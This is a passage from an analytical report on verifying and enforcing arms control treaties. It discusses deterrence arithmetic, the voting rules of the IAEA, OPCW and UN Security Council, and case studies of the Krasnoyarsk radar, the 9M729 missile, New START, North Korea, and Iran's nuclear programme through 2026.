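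SIPRI gives a similar account of the American weapons laboratories, where some leading scientists opposed a nuclear test ban and encouraged work on ways to evade it. The idea of muffling an explosion in a large cavity came from an effort to show that a ban on underground tests could not be verified. Years later, a Livermore scientist wrote a case against a test ban that did not mention verification. Doubts about verification can still be sound even when they serve an institution's interests. Estimates of missile accuracy or the size of an explosion have wide margins of error, and SIPRI observes that experts can honestly favour the reading that suits their employer.

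Gallagher blames both opponents and the superpowers' use of adversarial verification, in which each side watched and judged the other. She argues that this approach increased the pressure to cheat and to spy, and she wanted the parties to make more verification decisions jointly. Daley describes a partial precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Shared tests can reduce disagreement about what instruments detect, but not about how much doubt to accept.

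### Who makes the judgment

A single government can decide quickly and use secret intelligence without sharing it. It may also have a political stake in the conclusion, as Washington did over yellow rain. Few governments can check such a charge. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* points out that many countries lack the means to monitor treaties and must rely on international organisations.

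The governing bodies of the IAEA and the OPCW are also made up of governments, and their voting rules affect how easily they can reach a finding. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members and normally decides by a simple majority of those voting, so abstentions don't count. No member has a veto. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members and needs two-thirds of the whole membership, or 28 votes, on matters of substance, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A separate OPCW team can identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

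The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the burden on opponents of a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Starting an investigation is therefore much easier than condemning a state, in keeping with Tucker's two standards of proof.

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all member states, which neither of the other bodies can do. It needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. To impose sanctions, it has to find a threat to peace rather than a treaty violation, and its members may disagree about that threat even when they accept that a state has broken a treaty.

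Requiring several governments to agree does not necessarily weaken deterrence. Suppose each has a 0.8 chance of recognising a real breach and a 0.3 chance of wrongly condemning a complying state, and that a response always follows a finding. With the earlier values of V2 and V3, x + y must exceed 1.25. For one government acting alone, the total is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. If two governments must agree and they judge independently, x falls to 0.64 but y rises to 0.91, so the total rises slightly to 1.55. Even if five must agree, the total is about 1.33, which is still above 1.25.

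The result is very different if one of the five permanent members will always protect the violator. Then x is zero, and the total can't exceed 1 even if the Security Council never acts against an innocent state. A state with this protection can disregard the Council, however good the evidence, and need fear only what other governments would do outside it.

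## How states respond to a breach, and what makes the threat believable

A finding of violation does not oblige anyone to act. Governments that accept the finding still have to choose a response, pay for it and keep it up. A state considering a breach bases its estimate of r, the chance of a response, on whether it expects them to do so.

### Iklé's four consequences

Iklé's 1960 memorandum considered four consequences of a detected breach. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go beyond restoration.

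Iklé put little faith in world opinion. Roberts quotes his 1961 article: "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". Iklé had more hope for political and economic sanctions, but he expected them to restrain cautious governments better than adventurous ones. He also thought they would be hard to sustain, because the injured country might care more about its long-term policies than about answering a breach that had already succeeded. He thought sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures.

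Restorative military measures cancel the violator's advantage. For example, if one state secretly tests a new warhead, the other resumes testing until it has caught up. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent because the violator gains if it escapes detection or the injured state fails to respond, and otherwise ends up about where it would have been without a treaty. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the inspection game, C is then zero and the threshold for deterrence is 1.

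The threshold falls if the violator values the treaty. Suppose G is 4, and the violator would lose 2 if the treaty collapsed, because it would then face an unrestrained rival. The penalty from restoration, C, is then 2, and the threshold drops to 4/6, or about 0.67. If the violator would instead gain 1 from the treaty's end, C is −1 and the threshold is 4/3, so even certain detection and response will not deter it. Slow restoration can have the same effect, because the violator benefits from its lead while the other side catches up.

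Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if there had never been a treaty. Iklé argued that a breach should remove the injured state's doubts about the violator's aggressive intentions. The injured state would then give up negotiated restraint and spend more on arms, so the violator would have to weigh its short-term gain against a long-term military setback. If this setback added 14 to the loss of 2 in the example, C would be 16 and the threshold only 0.2.

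Punishing a breach is difficult because it also harms the state that responds. Iklé wrote that governments must show they are ready for a "double sacrifice" of a heavier economic burden for defence and the risk of a step-up in military competition. People who supported a treaty because it would save money and make war less likely would have to accept higher spending and a greater risk of war.

Some punishment may require no sacrifice for the treaty's sake. The legal scholar Andrew Blandford argues that breaking a security commitment signals a threatening lack of restraint, and that violators have consequently faced hostile alliances, rearmament by rivals and a loss of informal cooperation. The threat of rearmament is easier to believe because neighbours that rearm out of fear are acting in their own interest. But this threat probably adds little when the neighbours already regarded the violator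 as an enemy and had armed accordingly.

### What each response costs

Some sanctions work much faster than others. A ban on one component can halt a programme within months if the violator has no other supplier, while broad trade sanctions may take years to change a government's policy, if they change it at all. The target country's population bears most of the cost, but exporters and banks in the countries imposing the sanctions also lose business. Roberts notes that governments have learned to aim sanctions at companies engaged in illicit weapons work. This spares bystanders, though it may make the total penalty smaller.

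A government can suspend the benefits of a treaty quickly, sometimes in a day. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to a bilateral treaty to suspend or end it after the other party's material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The effect depends on which side benefited more from the treaty. A country that imports its reactor fuel suffers if suppliers cut it off, but ending mutual inspections leaves both sides with less information, and the side with weaker satellites loses more.

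Countermeasures in kind, in which the injured state does what the violator did, can be quick if the preparations are complete. A state with a test site ready can resume nuclear testing in weeks, but a new missile takes years and the state must pay for it. This response is unavailable for some weapons. Roberts points out that the United States would not answer Russian breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention by rebuilding the arsenal it had given up in 1969. It could instead invest in defences and in forces able to destroy the weapons. Such measures deter by reducing G, since a biological weapon is worth less against vaccinated troops.

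Military force can take effect within hours, but soldiers and civilians may die, and the target may strike back. Koch and colleagues conclude from three of their four cases that threatening military action may be the most effective inducement when a violator is authoritarian or accepted the agreement under duress. Carrying out the threat was less successful. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing inspectors. Koch and colleagues judge the bombing counterproductive, and inspectors did not return for almost four years. The invasion of 2003 settled the question of Iraq's weapons, but with enormous losses. Between nuclear powers, the prospect of mutual destruction largely rules out force, and even against a weaker state, such as Syria after its chemical attacks, governments may limit themselves to brief strikes.

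### Why injured states look away

In 1983, Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator and critic of arms control, wrote an article updating Iklé's account of inaction. The national security adviser sent it to the president that October, so it is now in *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), a folder of White House papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library.

Wallop thought politicians in a democracy would probably doubt that their evidence could convince the public unless the violator confessed. Many had also staked their reputations on the treaty. A leader who announced a violation would have to propose a new policy to offset it, which would look more expensive and frightening than carrying on. Wallop repeats Iklé's example of Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from acknowledging German violations of the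 Treaty of Versailles.

Governments also use continuing negotiations as an excuse not to respond, because it is never a good time to accuse the other side of bad faith. As the violator's arsenal grows, an understanding with it seems more valuable. Each ally then treats the others' hesitation as a reason to hesitate. Koch and colleagues describe this happening in the 1920s, when Britain sympathised with some German complaints about Versailles and France wanted strict enforcement but felt unable to act alone. By 1927 both were tired of enforcing the treaty's disarmament clauses. When Hitler openly renounced them in 1935, the two governments only protested.

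Wallop sometimes mistook well-founded doubt for evasion. He complained that American geophysicists had lobbied for a more lenient scale for estimating the size of Soviet underground tests because the old one kept producing apparent violations. Later work supported the correction, since the rock beneath the main Soviet test site transmits seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, which makes explosions there look larger.

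A government may also have good reason to tolerate a breach, even when it is certain that one occurred. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to the injured state, a breach reduces this to 8, and any serious response would destroy the treaty, reducing its value to 0. The state is then better off ignoring the breach. But a violator that understands this can commit several more breaches of the same size before the injured state has reason to act. The more valuable the treaty is to the injured state, the more breaches it has reason to tolerate.

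Koch and colleagues think differences in stakes and resolve may matter more than anything else. In their case studies of Germany, Iraq and North Korea, the violator generally cared far more about breaking the agreement than the enforcers cared about upholding it.

### Devices for making a response credible

Suppose that responding to a breach would bring the injured government 5 units of harm and 3 units of benefit. Responding would leave it 2 units worse off, so it does nothing, and the violator can predict this. If the government has publicly promised to respond, and breaking that promise would do 3 units of harm to its reputation, responding becomes the better choice. Responding also becomes the better choice if the government can reduce the harm of doing so from 5 units to 2. A third approach is to remove the government's choice about whether to respond.

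Governments can agree in advance which consequence will follow which breach. Koch and colleagues recommend identifying likely violations and possible responses before a treaty is ratified. They acknowledge that a government may be reluctant to reveal that it is preparing for cheating, but think revealing it would send a useful message. But if the government announces a red line and then does not enforce it, r falls for every later breach. A precise list may also help a violator choose a breach whose penalty it is willing to accept. And a list can omit the breach that actually happens. When the ABM Treaty was signed, American officials thought an illegal early-warning radar very unlikely, because they were almost certain to detect it.

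Automatic triggers go further by requiring a response once a specified event occurs. A US law of 1994 required sanctions against any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers that tested a nuclear device. When India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, the sanctions took effect within weeks. Neither country had joined the NPT, so this was not a treaty breach, but it shows that a legislature can undo an automatic penalty when the penalty hurts its own voters. By July, Congress had exempted farm exports to protect American growers, and in October it allowed the president to waive most of the remaining sanctions.

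A trigger that works reliably also responds to false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.05 a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 0.4. If officials review each alarm and stop four out of five false ones, the chance of an undeserved response over ten years falls to about 0.1. If they also dismiss one real breach in five, r, the chance of a response to a detected breach, falls from 1 to 0.8. That is a modest loss unless the deterrent was already weak.

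A false alarm can lead to real breaches. Suppose state A wrongly concludes that state B has exceeded a missile limit, and responds by exceeding the limit itself. B, which has complied throughout, sees A's breach and builds more missiles in return. A's satellites photograph the new missiles, and A takes them as proof that it was right. The two governments can then no longer easily establish who broke the treaty first. A pause before any irreversible step gives B time to show that it has complied, although a state that is cheating can use that time to finish the prohibited work.

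A snapback rule restores suspended sanctions unless a new decision stops them. Under the rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the UN Security Council had to vote to keep the sanctions suspended, so a veto would restore them instead of blocking them. This means an ally's veto cannot protect a violator, but it also lets a single accuser impose the penalty even if the others think the evidence is poor. The threat is hard to use against a small breach because it restores all the sanctions at once. Once a state has used it, the violator has less reason to stay in the agreement.

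A state can respond to a breach faster and more cheaply if it has already prepared a weapons programme of its own. In 1963, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty conditional on several safeguards, including readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the ban. Such preparations cost money every year, even if nobody cheats. They can also look like preparations for a breakout, giving the other side a reason to prepare its own.

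The injured state can respond in graduated steps, starting with mild, reversible measures and moving to harsher ones if the violator persists. This limits the harm from a false alarm, and allies may agree to the early steps more readily. But a determined violator can endure each step and keep working on the weapon. If it needs 12 months to finish and inspectors detect the breach after 3, three steps of 2 months each use up 6 of the remaining 9 months. That leaves 3 months, which is too short for a final step that needs 5 months to work.

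### Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729

The Soviet Union dismantled a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that breached a treaty with the United States. But Russia kept the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that breached another, the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

| Step | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | Decision reportedly in 1979, construction in 1981 or 1982 | Development by the mid-2000s, flight tests in the late 2000s |
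| US raises it privately | Autumn 1983, after finding the radar in July | 2013 |
| US accuses publicly | January 1984 | July 2014 |
| Moscow's defence | The radar is for tracking objects in space | No such missile exists; later, its range is below 500 km |
| Main US measures | May 1986: drops the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty | December 2017: trade restrictions on two Russian firms, research on a similar missile |
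| Outcome | September 1989: Moscow agrees to dismantle the radar | August 2019: the US leaves the treaty |

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. A state could stockpile interceptors in secret, but the large radars needed to direct them took five to seven years to build and were easy to see from space. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Siberia.

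Most former Soviet officials say that the radar was meant to fill a gap in early-warning coverage, and that permafrost would have made it difficult and expensive to build at Norilsk, a lawful site in the Arctic. Some American defence officials suspected that it was also meant to direct a nationwide missile defence. According to Russian accounts cited by Koch and colleagues, Soviet leaders knew the site violated the treaty and expected the United States to find the radar quickly, but thought it would object only to a technicality. They put p close to 1 and r close to zero, which is the calculation Iklé had warned about.

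American threats did little to correct Soviet violations. The measures Reagan announced in 1986 responded to the violations in general, and none targeted the Krasnoyarsk radar. In March 1987, he told Congress that compliance with existing commitments was an essential prerequisite for new agreements, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty. In August 1988, the Pentagon wanted to declare the radar a material breach, but the State Department objected, and the administration never did. The administration did say that it could not conclude a strategic arms treaty while the radar existed.

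Washington never dropped its demand that the radar come down. In October 1985, Soviet negotiators suggested stopping work on it if the United States stopped modernising its radars in Greenland and England. A Soviet memorandum of November 1987 listed, as a last resort, dismantling the radar's equipment in return for a ten-year promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. In 1988, Gorbachev offered to remove the equipment in exchange for a non-withdrawal agreement, and then to turn the site into an international space centre. Washington rejected all of this. In September 1989, Gorbachev gave up the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called it a "clear violation". Demolition was slow, but by February 1993 the 19-storey receiver building was down to five storeys.

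Russia's 9M729 missile was much harder to identify as a breach. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and its on-site inspections had ended in 2001. The treaty allowed the parties to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had exploited this by flying the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flying the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

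The Obama administration considered economic and military responses but publicly took none. Russia had begun to deploy the missile by early 2017. The United States did not publicly identify it by name until late that year, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the charge that Russia was violating the treaty in December 2018. In January 2019, Russia displayed what it said was the missile's canister and gave the missile's range as 480 km, but nobody could verify the range by looking at a stationary canister. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including placing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February. The treaty ended in August, and 16 days later the United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile.

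### Why only one of them ended in compliance

Koch and colleagues give most of the credit for Krasnoyarsk to American firmness, and the rest to Gorbachev's rise to power. But firmness does not distinguish Krasnoyarsk very well from the case of the 9M729, which two American administrations also insisted that Russia eliminate. Washington had also relaxed several of its own threats in the 1980s. Gorbachev's role is clearer, since he wanted better relations with the West and tighter control over his armed forces, but he defended the radar for more than four years before giving it up.

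A better explanation may be how much Moscow valued each treaty. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty because Reagan was pursuing a large missile defence programme. Its offer to give up the radar's equipment in return for a promise not to withdraw suggests that it valued the treaty more than the radar. But the INF Treaty had become a burden to Russia. In 2007, Putin complained in public that it bound only Russia and the United States while other countries were building the missiles it banned. Ending the treaty would therefore have been a real penalty in the ABM case, but was possibly a reward in the INF case, like the negative C in the earlier example. American withdrawal left Russia free to deploy the missile openly and allowed it to blame Washington for the treaty's collapse.

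The violations also differed in how easily Moscow could give them up. The radar was unfinished and not yet usable, whereas the 9M729 missile was already in service by the time the United States imposed specific penalties over it. Inspectors or satellites could confirm the demolition of the 80-metre-high radar building, but they would have had trouble confirming that Russia had destroyed every 9M729, because the missiles were mobile and closely resembled permitted ones.

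Russia may also have doubted that compliance would save the treaty. Some American officials wanted to leave it anyway, because it prevented the United States from matching China's large force of intermediate-range missiles. A threat to punish a breach works only if the violator believes that stopping the breach will prevent the punishment. We cannot tell from two cases how much each factor contributed, but none of them depends on the quality of detection alone.

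### The suspension of New START

In its last years, New START provided a test of countermeasures in kind. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, and in January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation. On 21 February 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would still observe the numerical limits. The treaty had a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid.

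Washington responded in stages. In March 2023, it stopped giving Russia its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces. On 1 June, it announced that it was also withholding most notifications about its missiles and launchers, revoking Russian inspectors' visas and no longer sharing telemetry, the technical data that missiles transmit during test flights. It described these measures as proportionate and reversible, and promised to lift them if Russia returned to compliance. Like Russia, it kept to the numerical limits.

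The response was fast, took little effort, and carried little risk of escalation. But it only restored parity, by withdrawing from Russia what Russia had withdrawn from the United States. Russia had already decided it could do without this information, so it had little reason to change course, and it never resumed inspections. A harsher response, such as adding warheads above the limits, would have put at risk the part of the treaty both sides still observed.

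As time passed without inspections, the United States became less certain that Russia was complying with the treaty's limits. In its report on 2024, the State Department said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, but it could not be sure. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The two governments had not turned this offer into a binding agreement when New START expired in February 2026.

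## North Korea, Iran and nuclear safeguards

When Russia suspended New START, the United States gathered the evidence, judged it and responded on its own. Under the NPT, different bodies carry out these tasks, and North Korea and Iran have tested this arrangement longer than any other states. North Korea exploded a nuclear device 14 years after inspectors caught it making a false declaration. Iran is not known to have built a bomb, but since June 2025 inspectors have been unable to check on its most highly enriched uranium.

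### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made this a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. The treaty allowed 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement. North Korea let this period lapse twice, according to Koch and colleagues, and then demanded that the United States first withdraw its nuclear weapons from South Korea. North Korea concluded the agreement only in April 1992, after Washington had announced the withdrawal. By then a reactor at Yongbyon had been running for about six years without inspectors.

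In May 1992, North Korea declared seven nuclear facilities and 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from spent fuel once, in 1990. Inspectors swabbed the equipment and took samples of the plutonium and the waste. Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-241, which slowly decays into americium. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has since built up shows when it took place. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium's composition also did not match that of the waste, though both should have come from the same fuel. North Korea had evidently made more plutonium than it admitted, but the inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American intelligence thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.

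The agency judged this evidence quickly. In September 1992, inspectors reported the discrepancies and asked to visit two undeclared sites that appeared to be waste stores in American satellite photographs. North Korea refused. In February 1993, the board demanded a special inspection, and in March North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the NPT. The board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, less than a year after the false declaration.

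In May 1993, the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, in return for American assurances against the use of force. It then allowed only limited inspections. In the spring of 1994, it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium North Korea had made earlier. The rods held enough plutonium for about five more bombs.

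### Why early detection did not stop the bomb

Detecting and judging North Korea's breach took less than a year, and the country needed many more years to test a bomb, but the response was slow. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korea had thousands of guns and rocket launchers near the border, many within range of Seoul, which is about 50 km from it. Koch and colleagues report that the military options risked hundreds of thousands of casualties.

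Few allies supported even economic sanctions. North Korea threatened several times in 1994 to answer them with military force, and South Korea and Japan may have believed the threats. This is what Iklé meant by a violator that can discourage the reaction to its breach. China could veto UN sanctions, and it supplied much of North Korea's fuel and food. It feared that if the North Korean government collapsed, refugees would cross the border and American troops would move closer to China. Without China, sanctions would have done North Korea little harm, because it hardly traded with the countries willing to impose them. Although the chance of detection, p, was close to 1, North Korea could therefore expect either no response or one it could absorb.

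The United States offered a bargain instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea would remain in the NPT, freeze its reactor and related plants, and eventually dismantle them. In return, an international consortium would supply heavy fuel oil and build two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bomb material. North Korea did not have to comply fully with safeguards until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, so the question of the missing plutonium remained unresolved.

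American accounts disagree about what produced this agreement. Roberts notes that the US negotiator, Robert Gallucci, considered sanctions instrumental in moving the North Korean leadership. Since the Security Council had not imposed any, the threat of new ones must have mattered most. Koch and colleagues emphasise the rewards, which they describe as payment for obligations that North Korea had already accepted. The threat and the rewards were both present, so the case is not evidence that either would have worked alone.

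The freeze lasted eight years. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed that the reactor was shut down and the fuel rods remained in storage. Work also stopped on two larger reactors that could have produced far more plutonium.

### The collapse of the Agreed Framework

The United States and its partners fell behind on their side of the bargain. The first light-water reactor was due around 2003, but builders did not pour its first concrete until August 2002. Oil deliveries were often late, and the United States did not substantially ease its trade restrictions until 2000. By the end of 2005, South Korea had spent about $1.45 billion on the consortium, Japan $499 million and the United States $405 million, but neither reactor was finished.

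North Korea was cheating as well. In October 2002, American officials confronted it with evidence of a secret uranium enrichment programme. They thought the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. The Agreed Framework mentioned only plutonium, but it also required North Korea to implement a 1992 agreement with South Korea that ruled out enrichment. Many observers still doubted that the programme was more than rudimentary. In 2010, North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a plant with 2,000 centrifuges. The visit established that the country could enrich uranium, but it remained unclear how far the programme had advanced by 2002.

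The consortium suspended oil deliveries from December 2002. Within weeks, North Korea cut the agency's seals, expelled its inspectors and prepared to restart the reactor. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. China prevented the Security Council from considering whether the withdrawal was legal, and the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea fired seven ballistic missiles in July 2006. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October that year.

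Koch and colleagues blame a cycle in which North Korea committed a provocation and the United States answered with concessions. In September 2005, for example, US Treasury action against a bank in Macao froze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea refused to carry out a disarmament agreement reached that month until it got the money back. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, Washington let it have the money, and the countries negotiating with it promised another 950,000 tons of oil or the equivalent. In Koch and colleagues' view, North Korea learned that a breach improved its bargaining position.

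Defenders of the Agreed Framework think the 2002 response was badly aimed. Enrichment was the slower route to a bomb, while the stored fuel rods could yield plutonium within months. When the consortium stopped oil shipments to punish North Korea for the enrichment programme, it also ended the arrangement that kept the rods in storage. North Korea soon separated their plutonium, and its first test almost certainly used plutonium. Cancelling a whole agreement over one breach can free the violator from limits it was still observing.

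Late deliveries cannot fully explain the cheating, because North Korea was acquiring centrifuge technology from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network in the late 1990s, while oil was arriving and the freeze was in force. North Korea may have wanted a hidden reserve in case the bargain failed, or it may never have intended to give up the bomb. Better American performance would have weakened only the first motive. The available evidence does not show which motive drove the cheating.

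### Iran's hidden sites and the first sanctions

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building them in secret was not clearly a breach, because Iran's safeguards arrangements at the time did not require it to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors who followed up in 2003 found that Iran had concealed uranium imports and enrichment experiments, some for well over a decade.

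The board delayed its judgment to leave room for a deal. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in October 2003. The board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, after Iran had resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. In February 2006, the board reported Iran to the Security Council, which demanded that Iran stop enrichment. The council imposed its first sanctions that December, 52 months after the exile group's announcement.

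Exposure had one apparent success, in Iran. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2003, probably because of international scrutiny and pressure. The IAEA later found that the organised effort had ended by then, though some work continued until 2009. The United States had invaded Iraq a few months before the halt, so fear of an invasion may have mattered as much as the discovery of Natanz.

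Sanctions did not stop Iran's enrichment programme. Iran was operating 164 centrifuges in early 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by 2013. In 2012, the United States and the European Union imposed much harsher sanctions on its banks and oil sales, and its oil exports fell by about half. Both sides then had strong reasons to negotiate, Iran to get relief from sanctions and the other governments to limit its centrifuges.

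### How the 2015 deal lengthened breakout

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. American officials estimated that Iran then needed two to three months to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The deal was meant to lengthen that time to about a year and keep it there for at least ten years.

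Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Producing a bomb's worth of uranium, taken here as 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 per cent enrichment, requires roughly 5,400 SWU from natural uranium but only about 1,500 from uranium already enriched to 3.67 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel. Most of the work therefore goes into the first few per cent of enrichment, so a large stock of reactor fuel, even a lawful one, shortens the time needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb.

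The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, about half the number it had been running. It also reduced the stock, capping it at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. That contains about 200 kg of uranium, enough for only a quarter of a bomb. The rest would have to come from natural uranium, bringing the total work to about 4,400 SWU. If each centrifuge provides 0.9 SWU a year, breakout takes roughly the following times.

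| Centrifuges enriching | Several tonnes of low-enriched uranium | 300 kg cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 5,060 | 4 months | 12 months |

Neither limit would have been enough alone. These figures leave out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and to turn the uranium into a weapon. They also assume that Iran uses its declared plants, where inspectors would quickly notice a breach. A secret plant would have given Iran more time before inspectors detected it, so the deal also gave them continuous surveillance of centrifuge production for 20 years and of uranium mills for 25. If Iran refused access to a suspect site, a joint commission could order access, in a process limited to 24 days. Critics thought Iran could remove small items in that time, though enriched uranium tends to leave traces.

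Critics objected more strongly to the deal's expiry dates. The limit on centrifuges would begin to lift after 10 years and the cap on the enriched uranium stockpile after 15, when the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb could again shrink to weeks. Supporters replied that Iran would still be bound by the NPT, and that a delay of 10 to 15 years was worth having.

### The snapback clause

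The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which ended six earlier resolutions on Iran but kept a way to restore them. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old resolutions came back into force, so Russia or China could not use a veto to block their return.

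The clause had foreseeable weaknesses. Iran stated in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying. The clause also punished only Iran. If the United States broke its promises, Iran's remedy was to reduce its own compliance. The Council's power to restore the sanctions was due to expire in October 2025.

### The American exit and Iran's response

IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nonetheless left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. According to KBC's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, he said the deal did too little to block Iran's path to a bomb. Iran stayed within the limits for another year while the European parties tried to preserve some of its trade. It then exceeded them step by step from mid-2019. It reached 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021, ended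 the additional inspections in February and reached 60 per cent in April, days after sabotage at Natanz.

The American exit affected Iran's incentives much as false alarms do. In the earlier example, x + y had to exceed 1.25 for a state to comply. If Washington imposes sanctions whatever Iran does, y, the chance that a compliant state goes unpunished, is zero, so the sum cannot exceed 1. Iran still had something to gain from the other parties, which may be why it waited a year and then moved gradually.

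Iran did not hide these steps, so detection was hardly an issue. The European governments opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not use snapback for more than five years, because they hoped to revive the deal and expected snapback to destroy it. The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (UN News, 2024) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board in June 2024 that Iran's enriched stock was still growing and that Iran had not readmitted several inspectors it had barred.

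By June 2025, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had reached 441 kg. Enriching enough of this for one bomb to 90 per cent takes about 75 separative work units (SWU), less than 2 per cent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. A thousand first-generation centrifuges could do it in about a month.

### The finding and the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost 20 years. The finding concerned man-made uranium particles at undeclared sites, which inspectors had been investigating for about six years, rather than the 60 per cent uranium. That month, as UN News (2025) reported, Grossi said that three such sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, some two decades before the finding, and that the agency could not tell whether the material was still outside safeguards.

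Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants. They also prevented the agency from inspecting a fourth, at Isfahan. Iran had just declared that plant, and the agency had planned to visit it on 13 June, according to *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan* (Murphy and Götz, 2026). The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of the month, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

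On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions, by notifying the Security Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran and the IAEA agreed on an inspection procedure in Cairo on 9 September, but the three governments considered it insufficient. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, so no veto was needed to defeat it. The six earlier resolutions took effect again on 27 September, three weeks before the option to restore them expired.

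The snapback clause worked as its drafters intended, but Iran had little left to lose. It had already lost most of its legal oil trade to American sanctions and its enrichment plants to bombing. Snapback restores sanctions without the risk of a veto, but enforcement still depends on individual governments. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored resolutions, and China was by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil.

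In November 2025, the board passed another resolution demanding access, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the agency had reported a week earlier that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement. The resolution therefore gave Iran a reason to end an agreement it was not following.

### Uranium that nobody can account for

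The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. After a ceasefire in April, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in June. It called for the enriched uranium to be, at a minimum, diluted in Iran under IAEA supervision. Within days the two governments disagreed about whether inspectors would be allowed back. A senior Iranian official said access to the damaged sites would have to wait for a final agreement and the lifting of all sanctions. The memorandum soon broke down in a dispute over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes the talks as still stalled on 1 December.

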